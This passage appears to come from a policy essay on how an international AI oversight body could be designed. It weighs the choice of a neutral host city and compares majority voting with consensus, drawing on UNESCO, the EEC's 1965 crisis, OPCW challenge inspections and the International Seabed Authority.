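A host state can also pressure an organization from inside its headquarters. In 1953 the Federal Bureau of Investigation worked in the UN's New York headquarters, with the secretary-general's permission, to fingerprint and question American staff. The next secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, made it leave that November. The US government would not have asked an organization in Geneva to let the FBI work in its building, although it could still have investigated American staff there.

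The seat also affects recruitment. Gray's results suggest that an unattractive city slowly weakens a secretariat, and *Understanding International Organizations’ Headquarters as Ecosystems*, a study of Geneva, argues that the host city affects how organizations work. AI specialists may care less about a city's safety and schools than about having other AI employers nearby, which would favor London or San Francisco over Vienna.

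Finally, a neutral seat can make it easier to found an organization. China might refuse to join a body in Washington, and the United States might refuse one in Shanghai. ITER suggests that rivals can sometimes agree on a host that isn't neutral, but its members were on much better terms in 2005 than the United States and China are now. Studies of existing organizations cannot measure this benefit, because they leave out organizations that rivals never managed to create.

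### What majority voting would cost

Founders could avoid the damage vetoes do by giving an AI body majority voting, but powerful states may then refuse to join, or may leave after losing a vote. Either would be worse for an AI body than for most organizations because it would depend so heavily on the United States and China. The finding that one withdrawal usually does little harm comes from organizations with many members, and few of those organizations depended as heavily on two countries.

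One membership vote cost UNESCO dues worth 22 percent of its budget. In 2011 its members admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, and American law then required the United States to stop paying. Debre and Dijkstra note that the staff led the response to the crisis, and the agency survived. But the United States left in 2018, returned in 2023, and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

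Even a planned move to majority voting can cause a crisis. The European Economic Community was due to decide more questions by majority from January 1966. In mid-1965, France stopped sending ministers to meetings in Brussels because it objected to this change and to a plan for financing farm policy. It returned after about seven months, when the six members agreed to keep talking whenever a country's very important interests were at stake. In practice, this gave each member an informal veto for many years. Founders who want an AI body to start with consensus and switch to majority voting after a decade would probably face a similar fight.

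The majority threshold matters less than it seems, because its effect depends on which countries are members. Suppose an AI body has 20 members: the United States and ten allies, China and four partners, and four countries close to neither.

- With a simple majority, 11 votes are enough, so the American side can decide everything alone.
- With a two-thirds rule, it needs 14 votes, including three of the four unaligned countries.
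- With a three-quarters rule, it needs 15 votes and can still outvote China if all four unaligned countries agree.

One more Chinese partner would change the last result. The body would have 21 members and need 16 votes, but the American side and the unaligned countries together would have only 15. China would therefore care at least as much about the list of members as about the voting rule, and the United States would have the same reason to bring in allies.

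Founders could also use different rules for different decisions. Under an unusual OPCW rule, a member can demand a surprise inspection of another member's site, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The accused state therefore cannot block it alone. No member has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows whether the rule would hold if a powerful state wanted to keep inspectors out.

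A similar rule could work for publishing test results. Suppose a government volunteers a model for testing and the evaluators find that it can help design a pathogen. The body would send the result to its members after 30 days unless three-quarters of them voted against it. The government could not suppress a bad result on its own, but knowing this, it might volunteer only models that it expected to pass.

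The United States and China are both unlikely to let other countries vote on who may enter their laboratories. A body could leave that decision to each government and use majority voting for its budget, staff and test methods. Both powers could then join with little risk, but the body would see only what they chose to show it.

The International Seabed Authority in Jamaica shows that concessions on voting may not be enough to persuade a state to join. The United States and other industrial countries objected to the original rules for deep-sea mining, partly because poorer states could outvote them. A 1994 agreement divided the authority's council into groups of states with different interests and let a majority within any one group block a decision. Most of the industrial countries then joined, but the United States did not, because the treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate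 and opponents there had other objections.
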